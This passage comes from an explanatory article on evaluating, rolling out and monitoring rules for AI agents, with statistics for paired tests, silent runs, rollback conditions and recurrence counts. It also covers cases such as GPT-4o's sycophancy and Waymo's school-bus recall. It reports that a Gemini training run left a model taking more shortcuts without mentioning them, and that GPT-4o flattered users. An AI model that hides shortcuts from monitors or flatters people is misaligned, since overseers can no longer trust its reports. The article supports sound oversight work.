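The trick is worth the effort because tests have bugs too. Zhang lists 10 defects in the scripts and prompts that decided whether a group of coding agents had finished their work properly. The scripts' own test suite found none of them, while a second AI agent acting as an independent tester found eight. One script counted a required test as present because the test's name appeared in a comment.

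### Why the same cases are enough for both versions

Letting both versions judge the same cases greatly reduces the labelling. Without a rule, 40 of the office's 1,000 shares go wrong, or 4%. With the narrow rule, 14 do, or 1.4%: two leaks and 12 false refusals. Suppose the operator measured the two error rates on separate random samples. One sample might happen to contain more improper shares than the other, and the samples have to be large enough for the rule's effect to stand out from this variation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs:

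cases in each sample = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and the answer is about 600 shares in each sample, or 1,200 labels.

If both versions judge the same shares, neither can get an easier sample. Let *b* be the share of cases that the new version corrects and *c* the share that it breaks:

cases needed = 7.85 × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/(*b* − *c*)²

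With *b* at 3.8% and *c* at 1.2%, this gives about 570 shares. Shares on which the versions agree can't affect the difference, so the reviewer has to label only the 29 or so on which they disagree, where 1,200 labels would otherwise be needed.

### Running silently, then releasing in stages

During a silent run, the system applies the rule to each live action and records the decision without enforcing it. This reveals faults that a replay misses. For example, the replay might predict 12 refusals a week while the silent run records 200, perhaps because the register of agreements responds too slowly and contractors seem to have no agreement. A week is enough to expose a fault like that. Leaks continue during a silent run, so it should be short unless a person has to approve the flagged shares.

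The operator then applies the rule to a small part of the traffic. Large companies often start with a few per cent, but in the office even a tenth of the shares would produce only five refusals a month, so half of the teams would be a more useful start. The operator should assign whole teams, not individual shares, because otherwise someone whose file the agent refuses could try again and get through.

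Before this release, the operator writes down a rollback condition, such as withdrawing the rule if at least six of the first ten files it refuses were proper. If 24% of the rule's refusals are wrong, as expected, the operator would withdraw it by mistake less than 2% of the time. If 80% are wrong, the operator would withdraw it 97% of the time. People who have spent weeks on a rule can usually find excuses for a bad result, and writing the condition beforehand makes that harder. It also fixes when to check, which avoids the problem of repeated testing.

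A rollback is possible only if the previous version is ready to restore. Rolling back can't retrieve a leaked file, so a rule that lets the system share more should be rolled out more slowly than one that makes it withhold files.

If the rule passes, the operator extends it to the remaining teams, perhaps in two steps, applying the same condition at each step. Later changes also need testing. Pan and colleagues treat a policy change as a repair, and recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model or tool and retesting the parts it affects.

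### Agreeing on the criteria with a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a change that meets the criteria without another application. If a change fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

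Rules based on incidents are harder to fit into this scheme, because nobody can list next year's incidents. An office can still agree on criteria for each type of rule. For example, a rule that holds files for approval might need only a clean regression test and a week of silent running, while a rule that allows more sharing might also need an audit and a director's consent.

### A release that passed its tests

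Fixed criteria can't catch a failure that nobody thought to measure. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains why it released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered its users. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people, and a trial that relies on users' approval can reward it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements.

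The company finished the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then committed to blocking future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to test specifically for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some versions before general release.

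This case involved a retrained model rather than a rule, but an office can miss problems with a rule in the same way. If it measures only leaks and refusals, it won't notice that the agent has begun to answer every question about contractors with a lecture on confidentiality. The rollback condition can therefore let a named person stop the release without a number to justify the decision.

### Has the failure stopped?

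After the release, the operator waits to see whether the failure returns. If reports arrive independently at an average of *m* a month, the chance of a month with none is e^(−*m*). If nothing has changed, a failure that was usually reported five times a month has a 0.7% chance of going a month without a report. For a failure usually reported once a month, the chance is 37%, and the operator needs three months without a report to bring it down to 5%.

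Those figures treat the usual rate as known. If the operator has records for only one earlier month, with five reports, and the later month has none, the evidence is weaker. If the rate has not changed, each report was equally likely to fall in either month, so the chance that all five fell in the earlier one is 1/2⁵, or 3%. With a year of earlier records averaging five reports a month, the chance that the later month has none is 0.8%.

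Reports that come in batches weaken the evidence more. If a month's five reports usually result from one bad instruction, and such instructions occur about once a month, the chance of a month with no reports is back to 37%.

People tend to write rules after an unusually bad month, so the month before a rule is a poor baseline. If five reports a month is normal and the rule followed a month with ten, the count would probably have halved without the rule. The baseline should come from a longer period.

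Few rules prevent every recurrence, and Zhang gives a simple model for those that prevent only some. Suppose a failure would occur *λ* times a month without the rule, and the rule prevents each occurrence with probability *d*. The rest still occur at random, at a rate of (1 − *d*)*λ* a month, so over *T* months:

chance of no recurrence = e^(−(1 − *d*)*λT*)

If a failure used to happen five times a month, a rule that prevents 80% of cases still leaves about one a month, so a single recurrence doesn't prove that the rule failed.

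Rearranging the formula shows how much silence can establish. With 95% confidence, *d* is at least 1 − 3/(*λT*).

| Usual failures a month | After 1 silent month | After 3 silent months | After 12 silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No conclusion | 0% | 75% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | 85% | 95% | 99% |

Each percentage is the smallest share of failures that the rule is likely to be preventing. If a failure used to happen once a month, a rule that misses a quarter of the cases could still go a full year with no reports.

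Under this model, recurrence counts are also a poor way to compare rules, because they depend on how common each failure would be without the rule as well as on how well the rule works. A rule that prevents 90% of a failure that would otherwise happen 20 times a month still leaves two recurrences a month, so it looks worse than a rule that prevents only half of a failure that would happen once a month. This may have affected Zhang's own data, which cover 104 rules for coding agents over 20 days. Of the 55 rules that named an automatic check, 5 had a recorded recurrence, compared with none of the 49 written only as advice. Zhang suspects that the checks were used for the most common failures, but there are too few recurrences to tell. The data also depend on agents and the operator writing down each recurrence, so some rules with no recorded recurrence may still have failed.

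### Fewer failures or fewer reports

All these calculations assume that people report failures as readily as before, which often isn't true after a new rule. Colleagues may think the problem is solved and stop looking for failures. The account manager who sent 14 of the office's 20 reports may go on leave. Publicity about the rule can instead lead people to report more failures.

The table compares three explanations for a hypothetical fall in reports from 20 to 5. It uses the number of shares in the log, an audit of 200 random shares and a monitor that catches 60% of leaks. The last three columns show average counts.

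| What happened | Shares | Leaks | Reports | Leaks in the audit | Leaks the monitor finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the usual month) | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| The rule prevents three-quarters of leaks | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| People use the agent less | 250 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| People report fewer leaks | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 8 | 24 |

The log shows whether use has fallen. The audit and the monitor don't depend on colleagues' complaints, so they can then distinguish a successful rule from a drop in reporting. An audit that usually finds eight leaks has only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer if the failure rate hasn't changed. If reports have fallen just as much among teams still working without the rule, the rule probably isn't the reason.

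AI models can also stop mentioning a failure. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

In September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo in the United States began to pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Many of the buses carried cameras, which provided an unusually good way to detect the failure independently of Waymo. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, contains Waymo's account of the cause, a software regression. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority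 vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, while Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

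Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three violations after that date, which is stronger evidence. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by late January. Four more violations in two months that included a school holiday suggest that the fix may have helped but did not end the problem.

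At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The November fix was for cars whose software classed them as in the way, so it could not have prevented this. Judged by its cause, the incident doesn't count against the fix, but it put the children boarding the bus in the same danger, so an operator should record both the cause and the outcome of each recurrence.

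On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The public filing hides the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

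"Most" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two periods differ in length. The installation ended eight weeks after the first known case, and the query came almost a year after that. If the count covers that whole time and the rate never changed, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only a bare majority did, the rate would have fallen by more than 80%. These estimates don't account for school holidays or changes in how much the cars drove, and the public can't make better ones without the total.

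Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. But a citation, like an incident report, exists only if somebody sees the violation and issues one. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past. Waymo's logs could supply the number of encounters, and footage from the buses' cameras could confirm the violations. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate.
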